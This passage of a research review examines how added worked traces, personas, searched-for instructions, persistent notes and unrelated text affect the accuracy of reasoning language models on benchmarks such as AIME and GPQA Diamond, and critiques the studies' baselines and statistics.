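*From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested added traces on five models that, unlike those Cheng and colleagues tested, write long reasoning themselves: three small Qwen3 models and two distilled R1 models with 7 and 32 billion weights. For each test question, a search program found the most similar problems in OpenThoughts-114k, a collection of about 114,000 solved problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles. These problems were added to the prompt with their full traces from DeepSeek-R1. The baseline prompt contained only the question.

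| Traces in the prompt | Change on AIME 2025 | Change on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| One | −6 to −16 points | −1 to −5 points |
| Three | up to −35 points | −4 to −8 points |

Accuracy fell for every model on both tests, and the losses grew as Wang and colleagues added traces. A six-point loss on AIME is two problems out of 30, which could be luck for any one model, but luck can't explain a 35-point loss, which is about ten problems.

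An unfamiliar style can't explain it either, at least for the distilled models, because their developers had trained them on R1's traces, the same kind that was added to the prompt.

The token limit may explain part of the accuracy loss with three traces. Wang and colleagues allowed up to about 32,000 tokens for the prompt and response together. The retrieved traces for AIME averaged 6,142 tokens, and the longest had 13,813. Three average traces take up more than 18,000 tokens, which leaves about 14,000 for the model's reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 averaged nearly 9,000 tokens on contest problems, so some responses probably hit the limit. This would have happened much less often with one trace, yet accuracy still fell. Ge and colleagues had found large gains from short fixed examples, but their baseline was probably faulty.

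### Where the harm occurs

Wang and colleagues split a model's output into two parts, the working and the answer. Call the question x, the working z and the answer y. The probability that the model produces a particular working and answer is

> p(y, z | x) = p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

where the bar means "given". In words, it is the chance of writing that working for this question, times the chance of giving that answer once the working is there. Now put a set of examples, D, in the prompt:

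> p(y, z | x, D) = p(z | x, D) × p(y | x, z, D)

D appears in both factors, so the examples can reduce accuracy at either stage. Suppose the leaflet trace from the first section precedes the printer question. The model might copy the doubling into its reasoning, which changes the first factor. Or it might reason correctly to 15 minutes but then give the leaflet answer, 8, which changes the second factor.

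To separate the trace's effect on the working from its effect on the answer, Wang and colleagues had a model write its working with one trace in view. They then removed the trace and had the model answer from the question and its own working, making the second factor p(y | x, z). This scored higher than the ordinary one-trace prompt on both tests but lower than zero-shot. Some of the harm therefore seems to occur at the answer stage, and the rest while the model writes its working.

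### Copying the steps and missing the method

Wang and colleagues then read failed attempts and described two kinds of mistake. In one, which they call semantic misleading, the model treats a similar-looking problem as the same problem and copies steps from it. Their example is an AIME 2025 question about the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once. The answer is the difference between 2025 and the count of those numbers that are divisible by 22.

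The retrieved example used the same digits, but the task was to form two four-digit numbers as close together as possible. Its solution split the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18. The model reused this idea and concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18.

The conclusion is correct, although Wang and colleagues present this as a misapplied shortcut. A number is divisible by 11 when those two sums differ by a multiple of 11. The eight digits add up to 36, so the difference must be even, which leaves 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would need sums of 29 and 7, but four different digits add up to at least 10, so both sums must be 18. The model left out the requirement that a number divisible by 22 also end in an even digit. Without that requirement the count is 4,608, twice the correct 2,304. The example had no such requirement,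 so a model that follows it closely can easily omit it.

The other mistake is failing to carry over the method from the retrieved example. In another AIME 2025 problem, eight people choose seats in a row of 16 chairs so that nobody sits next to two other people, and the task is to count the possible sets of chairs. The retrieved example had a rule against certain neighbours, and its solution turned that rule into a list of forbidden patterns by listing every adjacent pair. The same method works for the chairs and shows that no three in a row can be occupied.

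The model skipped the listing and applied the example's rule that no two people may sit next to each other. The eight empty chairs create nine gaps, counting both ends of the row. The wrong rule allows at most one person per gap, which gives 9 ways to seat eight people, while the correct rule allows up to two, which gives 2,907.

Science questions produced similar errors. One question was how far an unstable particle travels before it decays. The retrieved trace had steps for finding the particle's lifetime at rest, lengthening it to account for the particle's speed, and then calculating the distance. The model skipped the second step, so its distance was too short.

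These are selected cases, and Wang and colleagues don't count how often each mistake occurs. But a finding by Chung and colleagues supports the diagnosis of copying. On reasoning problems, models did worse with the most similar examples than with the least similar ones.

Chung and colleagues also tested whether reasoning models use the method in an example at all. They kept every example's question and answer but replaced all the workings with the working from the first example. This made almost no difference with 16 geometry examples, but with 128, accuracy fell by 1.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 2.5 for Qwen3-14B. The models therefore gained only a little from the correct workings, and only from a very long prompt of ordinary dataset solutions. According to *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), a further obstacle is that a borrowed strategy helps only if the model can carry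 it out.

### Insight-to-Solve

Wang and colleagues designed a remedy called Insight-to-Solve (I2S), which lets the model learn from an example without having the trace in view when it solves the new problem. It has three stages:

1. Compare the problems. The model reads both questions, without any solution, and writes down what they share and how they differ. For the printer question, it might note that both problems combine two rates, but that Ben is twice as fast in one and the second printer is half as fast in the other.
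2. Extract the method. The model reads the example's trace together with the comparison and lists the ideas that should carry over. The prompt tells it not to solve the new question yet. For the printers, the list could be "find each rate, add them, divide the total by the sum".
3. Solve the new problem. The model works on the question with the list of ideas in the prompt and the trace removed.

The third stage replaces p(z | x, D) with p(z | x, a), where a is the list of ideas. The actual prompt also contains the comparison and the example's question, so the model can still confuse the two problems, but it no longer has worked steps to copy.

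A longer version, I2S+, adds up to three rounds of revision. In each round, the model proposes possible errors in its reasoning and a check for each, picks the most useful check, and edits the reasoning.

Here are the results, averaged over five runs. For the two "vote" columns, the model sees no examples and answers the question 3 or 32 times, and the most common answer counts as its final answer. Wang and colleagues chose these numbers so that the model processes the question roughly as many times as it does with I2S and I2S+.

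| Test and model | Zero-shot | Vote of 3 | I2S | Vote of 32 | I2S+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, R1-7B | 42.0% | 46.7% | 48.0% | 52.0% | 51.3% |
| AIME 2025, R1-14B | 50.0% | 51.3% | 54.0% | 62.0% | 60.0% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0% | 39.3% | 41.3% | 44.7% | 42.7% |
| GPQA, R1-7B | 51.3% | 53.1% | 53.3% | 55.7% | 55.2% |
| GPQA, R1-14B | 59.5% | 59.5% | 59.6% | 60.3% | 63.0% |
| GPQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 39.0% | 40.1% | 40.3% | 41.9% | 42.4% |

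I2S scored higher than the zero-shot prompt in every row, whereas raw traces lowered scores. But asking the same question three times and taking a vote achieved most of the same gain. I2S beat the three-answer vote by less than one problem on AIME and less than half a question on GPQA. A vote over 32 answers beat I2S+ on AIME for all three models, while I2S+ did better on GPQA for two of them.

Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and rewrites its own draft without any example, also did well. R1-14B scored 56.7% on AIME with Self-Refine, against 54.0% with I2S, and Self-Refine beat I2S on GPQA for all three models. Much of the gain from I2S+ may therefore come from revising the answer. Running I2S with an unrelated example would show how much the retrieved one contributes, but Wang and colleagues report no such control.

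GPT-4.1 gained the most, rising from 34% to 48% on AIME. That is about four more problems out of 30, too few to rule out luck even when averaged over five runs. GPT-4.1 is also not a reasoning model, so three stages of written analysis might help it even without an example.

OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gained 2.7 points on AIME, less than one problem, and 1.7 points on GPQA, about three questions. Both gains are well within chance variation. Each answer also requires at least three calls to the model, one of them with a trace of several thousand tokens in its input.

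### Pieces and summaries of traces

The best results for traces come from a newer experiment, again without giving the model whole traces. In *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*, Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a pool of about 59,000 problems, mostly mathematics, with traces from Google's Gemini-2-thinking. For each question, a search program retrieved three items from the pool. The items were whole traces, 512-token pieces, or versions that a small, cheap model had rewritten as a list of steps, a summary of the main idea, or a list of likely mistakes.

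This table gives the scores on the 60 problems of AIME 2025 and 2026:

| Added to the question | GPT-5 | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.7% | 78.3% | 53.3% |
| Random web passages | 86.7% | 73.3% | 53.3% |
| Whole traces | 86.7% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Pieces of traces | 91.7% | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| Lists of steps | 91.7% | 81.7% | 73.3% |
| Summaries | 88.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
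| Lists of likely mistakes | 93.3% | 81.7% | 76.7% |

On AIME, adding whole reasoning traces left GPT-5's score unchanged, lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by five points and raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's by twenty. On GPQA Diamond, whole traces lowered all three models' scores by 1.0 to 3.0 points, which is consistent with Wang and colleagues' results. Adding pieces of the traces or rewritten versions of them raised every AIME score. With these, GPT-5 solved between one and four more of the 60 problems.

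Arabzadeh and colleagues describe these scores as averages over eight answers per problem, but every score in the table equals a whole number of problems out of 60, which such averages would rarely do. The scores may instead be based on one mark per problem, which would make gains of a few problems less certain.

Gemini's gain is too large to be luck, but its baseline looks weak. Arabzadeh and colleagues limited responses to about 16,000 tokens, and in the one case they describe in detail, all eight of Gemini's answers without retrieved text broke off mid-sentence. When the prompt included retrieved lists of likely mistakes, seven of eight answers were correct. The problem was about sets of whole numbers, and its solution depends on factorising 4,040. The lists, as printed, concerned other problems about sets and didn't mention factorising. It's hard to see how they could have taught Gemini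 the method, but they may have led it to a shorter solution that fitted within the limit. Adding random passages left the AIME score at 53.3%, so merely adding text was not enough.

The effect depended heavily on which model wrote the traces. When Arabzadeh and colleagues used traces of the same problems from GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini's score on AIME fell from 53.3% to 45.0%, and GPT-5's score on GPQA fell from 83.8% to 52.0%. Traces from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, did not change GPT-5's score on AIME. Anyone building such a pool would have to test it on each model before relying on it.

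Four weaker open models gained more from rewriting. On MATH, raw pieces of traces changed their scores by between −2.5 and +2.2 points, while lists of steps raised them by 6.8 to 13.6 points. These results need more caution than the AIME ones because the pool is more likely to contain near copies of MATH questions. MATH dates from 2021, while the AIME problems were newer than the problem collections in the pool. Arabzadeh and colleagues removed items that shared long runs of words with a test question, but that filter can miss paraphrases.

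Rewriting all 59,000 traces in three ways cost about $65. With the best rewritten version for each test, GPT-5 cost less to run, at 1.04 cents a question instead of 1.22, because it wrote less. Arabzadeh and colleagues chose those versions by their scores on the test questions themselves, so the accuracy reported at the lower cost is probably somewhat too high.

### Trace length and base models

A base model depends on its examples more than the models above do. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* describes how Yandex, while developing its own base model, varied the length of the reasoning in the examples on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. Longer traces generally raised scores, although individual models responded differently. Yandex then chose a set of examples that worked well for several models. With five examples containing long reasoning, its model scored 91.1%.

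On harder problems, examples can instead limit how long a model reasons. A trace long enough for a MATH problem may be far too short for an olympiad problem, and a base model tends to stop at about the length of its examples. Ge and colleagues saw a similar effect when R1 models imitated short worked solutions. Unrelated text in the prompt can also shorten a model's reasoning, as the next section explains.

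Yandex therefore tested the harder problems zero-shot and reported pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. Its model scored 96.7% on AIME 2026 with 32 attempts per problem. This is very different from ordinary accuracy, because a model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts.

One test, a set of programming problems called LiveCodeBench, allows a rough comparison of the two approaches. Yandex measured single-attempt accuracy on it with one reasoning example and with none.

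| Base model | One example | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B | 50.5% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 50.4% | 51.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 50.4% | 34.7% |

The three models scored about the same with one example but were 26 points apart without one. Yandex ran the one-example prompts at temperature 0 and the others at temperature 1, so the gaps aren't due to the example alone. Yandex's own model, which had a final stage of training on 280 billion tokens of reasoning and computer tasks, did better when nothing in the prompt suggested how long to reason. Nemotron and DeepSeek-V4-Flash seem to have needed the example to get started. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 38.1% with one example and close to zero on the harder tests without any.

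## Adding instructions, notes or other text

Besides solved problems, people add to their prompts documents, notes from earlier questions, instructions to act as an expert, or offers of money. Some of this text supplies facts that the model lacks, which can turn a wrong answer into a right one. The rest is only advice on how to work, and it has helped much less on hard reasoning tests. Unrelated text often makes a reasoning model write less reasoning.

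### Facts and advice

Suppose the printer question from the first section left out the second printer's speed. A model could not work out the answer, however long it reasoned. Adding the line "The second printer prints 6 pages a minute" would make the question easy again, but adding "You are an expert in office equipment" would not help.

The missing facts are often too new or too obscure for the model's training data. In *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote kernels for a recent AMD processor. Kernels are small programs that do heavy arithmetic on a chip. The model could revise each one up to ten times after seeing error messages and speed measurements. Its kernels used an average of 4.25% of the chip's capacity for parallel arithmetic. When a search program added relevant pages from the technical manuals to the prompt, the average rose to 16.33%.

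AIME problems contain every fact needed to solve them, and the best models can already recall nearly all the facts needed for GPQA Diamond. On such tests, added text can do little except change how a model works through the problems.

### Personas, threats and tips

In *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?* (August 2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at Wharton tested the popular claim that a model does better when users threaten it or offer it a tip. They gave GPQA Diamond and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two Gemini Flash models and the reasoning model o4-mini. They asked each question 25 times with a plain prompt and 25 times with each of eight additions, including "If you get this wrong, I will kick a puppy!", a promised tip of a trillion dollars, and an email threatening to shut the model down.

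With eight additions and five models, each test involves 40 comparisons, and about two of them would look significant by chance. On GPQA Diamond, five differences were significant, all for the Gemini models. The only one reported in detail, a 4.0-point difference for Gemini 2.0 Flash (p = 0.002), would not be significant after correcting for 40 comparisons. Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse with the email because it replied to it instead of answering the question.

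The only notable gain was nearly 10 points, for Gemini 2.0 Flash on the engineering questions. The prompt combined an expert role, a mention of a mother with cancer and an offer of a billion dollars, so the experiment can't show which part helped.

Meincke and colleagues also found that an addition could change accuracy on a single question by up to 36 percentage points, and concluded that the effects are unpredictable. Random variation may explain much of this difference. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, the difference between two batches of 25 answers has a standard error of 14 percentage points. GPQA Diamond alone provides 7,920 such comparisons, so some large gaps would appear even if the additions had no effect.

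Expert roles have worked better than threats, but the gains are small. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on 27 sets of questions, including GSM8K, MATH and parts of MMLU-Pro. Some roles were the same for every question in a subject, such as "You are an expert in math". A second model wrote the others to suit each question, at one of three levels of detail, such as history, ancient history or Minoan civilisation.

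Giving a model an expert role raised its accuracy or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the sets, depending on the model and the type of role. Llama-3.1-70B did best, improving on 37% of the sets and getting worse on none when the expert had the middle level of specialism. With the narrowest experts, Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of the sets and improved on half as many. Across all the models, each step towards a narrower specialism raised accuracy by 0.8 points. Roles tended to help in history but made no difference or did harm in physics and engineering.

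Irrelevant details could do more damage. When Luz de Araujo and colleagues also gave the models names and favourite colours, the worst of these lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in one case. The worst name or colour changed accuracy significantly on 14% to 59% of the sets, depending on the model. Picking the worst of six colours or twelve names exaggerates the harm, just as picking the best of many prompts exaggerates a gain, but luck can't explain significant changes on 59% of the sets.

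A larger study reported gains of up to 44 points from expert roles. Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested 20 models on seven older tests. Their prompt told the model that it was, for example, an expert mathematician and should use that knowledge to think step by step. These are some of their results:

| Model and test | Question only | Step-by-step instruction | Best expert role |
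|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B, AQuA (algebra) | 20.9% | 23.2% | 67.3% |
| Gemma3-12B, OpenBookQA (school science) | 85.4% | 32.8% | 51.4% |
| Gemma2-9B, OpenBookQA | 88.6% | 47.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-4.1, AQuA | 80.3% | 67.7% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 86.8% | 87.0% | 85.8% |

The baseline for the 44-point gain looks broken. Without a role, Gemma3-12B scored about 20% on AQuA, which is what guessing would give on five-option questions. Qwen2.5-14B, a model of similar size, scored 66.9% when given only the question. The losses on OpenBookQA are just as hard to believe, since a role should not remove half of a model's knowledge of school science.

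The likely cause is how the scoring program extracted answers. It generally took the first letter or number that could be an answer, so it could pick up a letter from the model's reasoning instead of its final answer. A role that changes how a response begins could therefore raise or lower the score a lot. When Khan and colleagues told Gemma2-9B to be a poet, it scored 3.9% on AQuA, far below chance.

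They also reported only the best role and position for each model and test, which favours roles. Even so, four of the five OpenAI models scored lower on GSM8K with the best role than with the better of the two plain prompts. On AQuA, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini each answered two more questions correctly with the politician role than with the best expert role.

The disagreement between these studies therefore seems to come mostly from baselines and scoring. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) describes earlier findings on roles as mixed, and similar faults may explain some of that. The evidence on reasoning models is thin, since o4-mini was the only one in the three experiments, and it showed no significant change on GPQA Diamond. Tests of a role should also include an irrelevant line such as "Your favorite color is green", because if the role does no better than that line,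 the expertise isn't what helped.

### Instructions found by search

A program can also search for instructions that work. This is called prompt optimisation, and it repeats a loop of proposing a prompt, scoring it, keeping it if it does better, and revising it. The GEPA method works like this:

1. Start with a plain prompt and split the practice questions into a learning set and a selection set.
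2. Run the prompt on a few learning questions, and record the model's working, the scores and any feedback, such as error messages.
3. Give these records to a language model, which looks for the causes of the mistakes and writes a revised prompt.
4. Run the revised prompt on the same few questions. If it scores higher, keep it and score it on the selection set. Otherwise drop it.
5. Return to step 2 with one of the kept prompts. When the budget runs out, take the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

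In step 5, GEPA picks the prompt to revise at random from those with the top score on at least one selection question, rather than always choosing the one with the best average. It does this so that it doesn't use its whole budget revising one prompt that did well early.

For AIME, Agrawal and colleagues used the 90 problems from 2022 to 2024 for practice and the 30 from 2025 for the test, with five answers to each. In *p1*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) later tried GEPA with the 30 problems from 2024 as practice and compared it with their own method, also called p1. In the table, the rows with 90 practice problems are from the GEPA paper and the others from the p1 paper.

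| Method | Model | Practice problems | AIME 2025 before | AIME 2025 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | GPT-4.1 mini | 90 | 49.3% | 59.3% |
| GEPA | Qwen3-8B | 90 | 27.3% | 32.0% |
| GEPA | Qwen3-4B | 30 | 47.0% | 46.9% |
| GEPA | Qwen3-1.7B | 30 | 35.6% | 34.2% |
| p1 | Qwen3-4B | 2 | 47.0% | 54.0% |
| p1 | Qwen3-1.7B | 2 | 35.6% | 37.0% |

GPT-4.1 mini's ten-point gain equals three problems out of 30. Random variation in the answers alone gives each score in the first two rows a standard error of up to 4 points, so the ten-point gain may well be real, but the 4.7-point gain could be chance. The prompt that GEPA wrote for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's score by only 3.3 points.

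GEPA helped far more on HotpotQA, a test in which the model has to find and combine facts from several documents. GPT-4.1 mini's score rose from 38.0% to 69.0%. The starting prompt for one step only told the model to produce a search query. GEPA's version explained that this was a second search, which should look for documents the first had missed. The model couldn't know that without being told, so the added text is closer to a missing fact than to advice on how to think.

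Gao and colleagues explain why searching is harder on contest mathematics. Suppose N prompts each get M answers to one practice question, and prompt n has a true success rate of pₙ. The expected variance of the N measured scores is

> (N − 1)/N² × Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M + (1/N) × Σ (pₙ − p̄)²

where Σ means adding up over the prompts and p̄ is the average success rate. The part before the plus sign is noise from random answers, and the part after it comes from real differences between prompts. With two prompts whose true rates are 45% and 55%, and 16 answers each, the noise is 0.0077 and the real difference is 0.0025. The search would mostly be following luck.

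Using more practice problems reduces the noise, but on AIME it also shrinks the real differences between prompts, because a prompt that helps with one problem may hurt with another. The p1 method therefore tries many prompts on the practice problems and keeps only a few problems, usually two, on which the prompts truly differ. It then uses reinforcement learning to train a model that writes prompts for those problems.

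The winning prompt for Qwen3-4B is unusual in that it almost describes a reasoning trace. It tells the model to write a raw stream of thought without tidy formatting and to "Include every idea, dead ends, alternative approaches, confusion, doubts" and backtracking. This version of Qwen3-4B is instruction-tuned, so the prompt probably helped by making it write more like a reasoning model. GEPA's prompt for the same model included a rule about line segments between the two axes of a graph, which is useful for very few problems.

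The result depends heavily on the practice problems. A different pair gave 50.1% on AIME 2025, and one problem alone gave 45.0%, below the baseline. Quoting only the best run therefore overstates the method's benefit. But the best run also gained 7.9 points on AIME 2026, and 4.7 and 1.5 points on two rounds of the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, so luck is unlikely to explain all of the improvement. Qwen3-1.7B gained at most about two points on any of the four tests.

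### Notes from earlier problems

A model normally starts each question afresh, so it has to rediscover a useful method every time. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) gave models a page of notes that carries over from one question to the next. The model revises the notes as it goes, keeping formulas, methods and code that seem useful, but it is never told whether its answers were right. One version also looks up the three most similar earlier questions and the model's answers to them, then updates the notes before answering.

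Suzgun and colleagues ran a good control in which they gave the model the same instructions, including advice to write and run Python code, but kept the notes empty.

| Test | Model | Plain prompt | Instructions, empty notes | Notes with lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2020–24 (133 problems) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.7% | 30.1% | 40.6% |
| AIME 2020–24 (133 problems) | GPT-4o | 9.8% | 24.1% | 24.8% |
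| GPQA Diamond | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.6% | 60.1% | 68.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4o | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| Game of 24 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.0% | 10.0% | 14.0% |
| Game of 24 | GPT-4o | 10.0% | 19.0% | 99.0% |
| Math Equation Balancer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44.8% | 56.4% | 97.8% |
| Math Equation Balancer | GPT-4o | 50.0% | 88.0% | 99.2% |

The instructions produced most of the improvement on AIME, accounting for 23 of the 34 points Claude gained and 14 of the 15 GPT-4o gained. The notes added about 10 points for Claude and less than one for GPT-4o. Claude's gain of about 18 questions on GPQA Diamond is the best evidence here that notes help on a hard science test, but GPT-4o gained nothing from them on that test.

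The largest gains came on puzzles that all have the same form. In Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers to make 24, and in Math Equation Balancer it must fill in the missing signs in equations such as 1 ? 2 ? 3 = 6. Early in the Game of 24 run, GPT-4o wrote a Python program that tries every combination, saved it in the notes and reused it for the remaining puzzles. Claude kept doing the arithmetic by hand and gained two points. Nearly all of GPT-4o's 100 results depended on that one program, so they shouldn't count as 100 independent pieces of evidence.

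Suzgun and colleagues report minimal or inconsistent improvements for the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1. They suggest that these models were too weak to produce reliable strategies and wrote solutions that were too long. Weakness is an unlikely explanation, since both models were better than GPT-4o at contest mathematics. The models may already have been using the methods.

Notes seem most useful for tasks that involve unfamiliar tools or conventions. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes ACE, a system that keeps notes as a list of short items and adds or edits a few at a time. ACE was designed this way because a model that rewrites all its notes at once can lose most of them. In one run, notes of 18,282 tokens shrank to 122 in a single step, and accuracy dropped from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the model scored without notes.

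ACE was tested mainly on AppWorld, where a model has to operate apps such as email by writing code, and on financial reports with their own system of labels. Its average gains over strong alternatives were 10.6% on AppWorld and 8.6% on the financial reports (the results table gives gains in percentage points). The notes for AppWorld contain working code and details of how the apps behave, which the model would otherwise have to find out by trial and error. The main experiments include no contest mathematics or graduate science, so ACE's gains are a poor guide to how notes would affect accuracy in those subjects.

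### Unrelated text

Unrelated text can lower accuracy even when the model recognises it as irrelevant. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested five reasoning models on 400 olympiad-level problems from IMO-AnswerBench. Each problem appeared alone, after a long stretch of Shakespeare's plays, as the second question in a chat, or alongside another problem in the same prompt.

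| Model | Alone | After Shakespeare | Second in a chat | Two problems together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 67.0% | 62.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 71.0% | 52.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73.8% | 64.0% | 69.3% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 80.3% | 82.5% | 67.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 72.8% | 65.0% |

The paper reports that accuracy fell by 9% to 15% for four of the models. These figures are percentage points, and they match the column for two problems together, where Gemma 4 fell further, by 19.9 points. Solving two problems is also twice the work, so that column is weak evidence about the effect of added text. Adding only Shakespeare lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 9.8 points. Accuracy fell for every model, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

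Reasoning usually became shorter as well. It shrank most, by 74%, for Gemini 3 Flash on GPQA Diamond when the question came second in a chat, but accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%. On the same test, when text by Shakespeare came before the question, GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning shrank from 10,762 tokens to 3,711 and its accuracy dropped from 78.3% to 57.6%. On IMO-AnswerBench, the harm was mainly on medium and hard problems.

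The models shortened their reasoning mostly by checking their answers less. In Qwen3-32B's traces on MATH problems, the Shakespeare text shortened the part before the first candidate answer by 12% and the part after it by 36%. Rodionov and colleagues then cut the last 64 tokens off finished traces and let the model continue. It ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time with no added text and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare. With the Shakespeare text, it also wrote words such as "wait" and "but" less often.

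Asking for thorough reasoning did not undo the effect of putting Shakespeare before the problem. With the Shakespeare text included, the request made GPT-OSS-120B write about 14% more, but its accuracy was 61.8%, against 64.0% without the request. Its reasoning was still about half as long as with the same request and no Shakespeare.

A few irrelevant sentences can also make a model fail to fill in its answer. Agrawal and colleagues ran their search in reverse to find harmless-looking trivia that would lower accuracy. The resulting prompt, which included remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, lowered GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%. The model usually copied the placeholder from the formatting instruction, the words "final answer" in angle brackets, instead of replacing it with a number. An answer format without a placeholder might have prevented most of that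 loss.

Anyone testing notes or documents should include a control prompt with unrelated text of the same length. Comparing it with the plain prompt shows how much the extra length lowers accuracy, and comparing it with the prompt containing the notes or documents shows what their content adds. Arabzadeh and colleagues used random web passages as this control in their tests of reasoning traces.

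## Why examples add little, and the tasks where they help

In the last section, added text helped most when it contained a fact the model lacked. Similarly, worked examples seem to raise accuracy when they supply something that neither the question nor the model's training provides. On most reasoning tests, a current model already has nearly everything an example could give it.

An example can supply:

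- an answer format, such as a number after four hash marks
- the habit of reasoning, meaning that the model writes out its steps before it answers
- a hidden rule, which the person who set the task follows but doesn't state, so that the model has to infer it from inputs and outputs
- a local convention, such as a company's product codes, which is arbitrary and so can't be worked out by reasoning alone

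The printer question needs none of these as long as the prompt asks for steps and states the answer format. But suppose a print shop bills in four-minute "slots", always rounds up, and asks how many slots the job takes without explaining what a slot is. The 15-minute job takes 4 slots, because 15 ÷ 4 = 3.75, which rounds up to 4. No model could work that out from the question alone, but two or three solved examples would probably make the rule clear.

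### Sorting 100 wrong answers by cause

A tester can estimate in advance how much examples could help by reading the model's mistakes. In this invented case, a model answers 500 contest problems and gets 400 right. The tester sorts the other 100 by cause:

| Cause | Wrong answers | Could an example repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a method that can't solve the problem | 38 | Rarely |
| Slipped in algebra or arithmetic | 27 | No |
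| Misread the question | 14 | No |
| Gave a correct answer that the scoring program couldn't read | 7 | Yes |
| Used another convention, such as counting 0 as a natural number | 5 | Yes |
| Gave a correct answer, but the answer key is wrong | 5 | No |
| Answered without writing any steps | 4 | Yes |

Examples could fix 16 of these answers, which would raise accuracy from 80% to 83.2%. But any change to the prompt also turns some right answers into wrong ones. If that happens to 2% of the 400 right answers, the model loses 8, for a net gain of 8 questions, or 1.6 points. With so few changed answers, a split of 16 to 8 could easily be due to chance.

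One sentence about the answer format and another asking for steps would probably fix 11 of the 16 errors. Compared with that better zero-shot prompt, examples would fix only the 5 convention errors and make 8 correct answers wrong, a net loss.

By contrast, if a model had to sort invoices into thirty codes specific to one firm, nearly all its errors would come from not knowing the codes, and examples could fix most of them.

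### Wrong labels and borrowed examples

Some of the earliest evidence for this explanation comes from examples with wrong answers. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested classification and multiple-choice tasks, in which each example pairs a text with a label, such as a film review with "positive" or "negative". When they replaced the labels in the examples with random ones, so that a glowing review might be labelled "negative", accuracy fell only slightly.

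Accuracy still fell when the examples didn't show the possible labels or the kind of text to expect. When a model didn't know the possible labels, examples labelled with random English words worked better than examples with no labels. This is probably because the models could already tell a good review from a bad one and needed the examples only to see what an answer looks like.

These were older models, and classification takes little multi-step reasoning. Wrong labels must also do more harm when the link between text and label is arbitrary, as with the invoice codes.

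Kojima and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2022 when they put worked examples from a multiple-choice test of common sense before mathematics questions. AQUA's algebra questions are also multiple-choice, while MultiArith's word problems need a number as the answer.

| Prompt for text-davinci-002 | AQUA | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 22.4% | 17.7% |
| Common-sense examples with steps | 31.9% | 27.0% |
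| Step-by-step instruction, no examples | 33.5% | 78.7% |
| Mathematics examples with steps | 39.0% | 88.2% |

The borrowed examples added about nine points on both AQUA and MultiArith. This was more than half of the gain from mathematics examples on AQUA, but only about an eighth on MultiArith, where mathematics examples helped far more. Because the borrowed examples added about the same amount on both tests, the results only partly support Kojima and colleagues' conclusion that models use examples mostly to pick up the repeated format.

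Models can be prompted to reason with even less than an example. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 openings for the model's answer on MultiArith. The single word "First," gave 77.3% accuracy, almost as high as "Let's think step by step". "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8%, about the same as no opening at all. If one word can get a model to reason, the model already has the ability, and developers have since trained models to reason without any such cue.

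### Damaged examples

To test whether recent models use the content of worked examples, Cheng and colleagues replaced words in the examples with "XXX" (the noise test described in the section on baselines). The scores of the Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K and MATH barely changed.

With the scoring fixed and an instruction to reason in every prompt, the examples did not need to show the models the answer format or get them to reason. GSM8K and MATH have no hidden rules either, so the explanation predicts this result. The noise test adds less evidence than it seems to, because the intact examples had given these models almost no gain over the zero-shot prompt, and damaging them could remove little benefit. The test would be more informative on a task where examples do help.

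Cheng and colleagues hypothesize that models are like students, who rely on worked examples as beginners and on their own knowledge later. This fits the gains they found for weak and older models.

### What attention maps can show

Cheng and colleagues also looked inside Qwen2.5-7B to see whether it was reading the examples. Each layer of a model contains several attention heads, units that fetch information from earlier tokens. A head gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Its output is

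> output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

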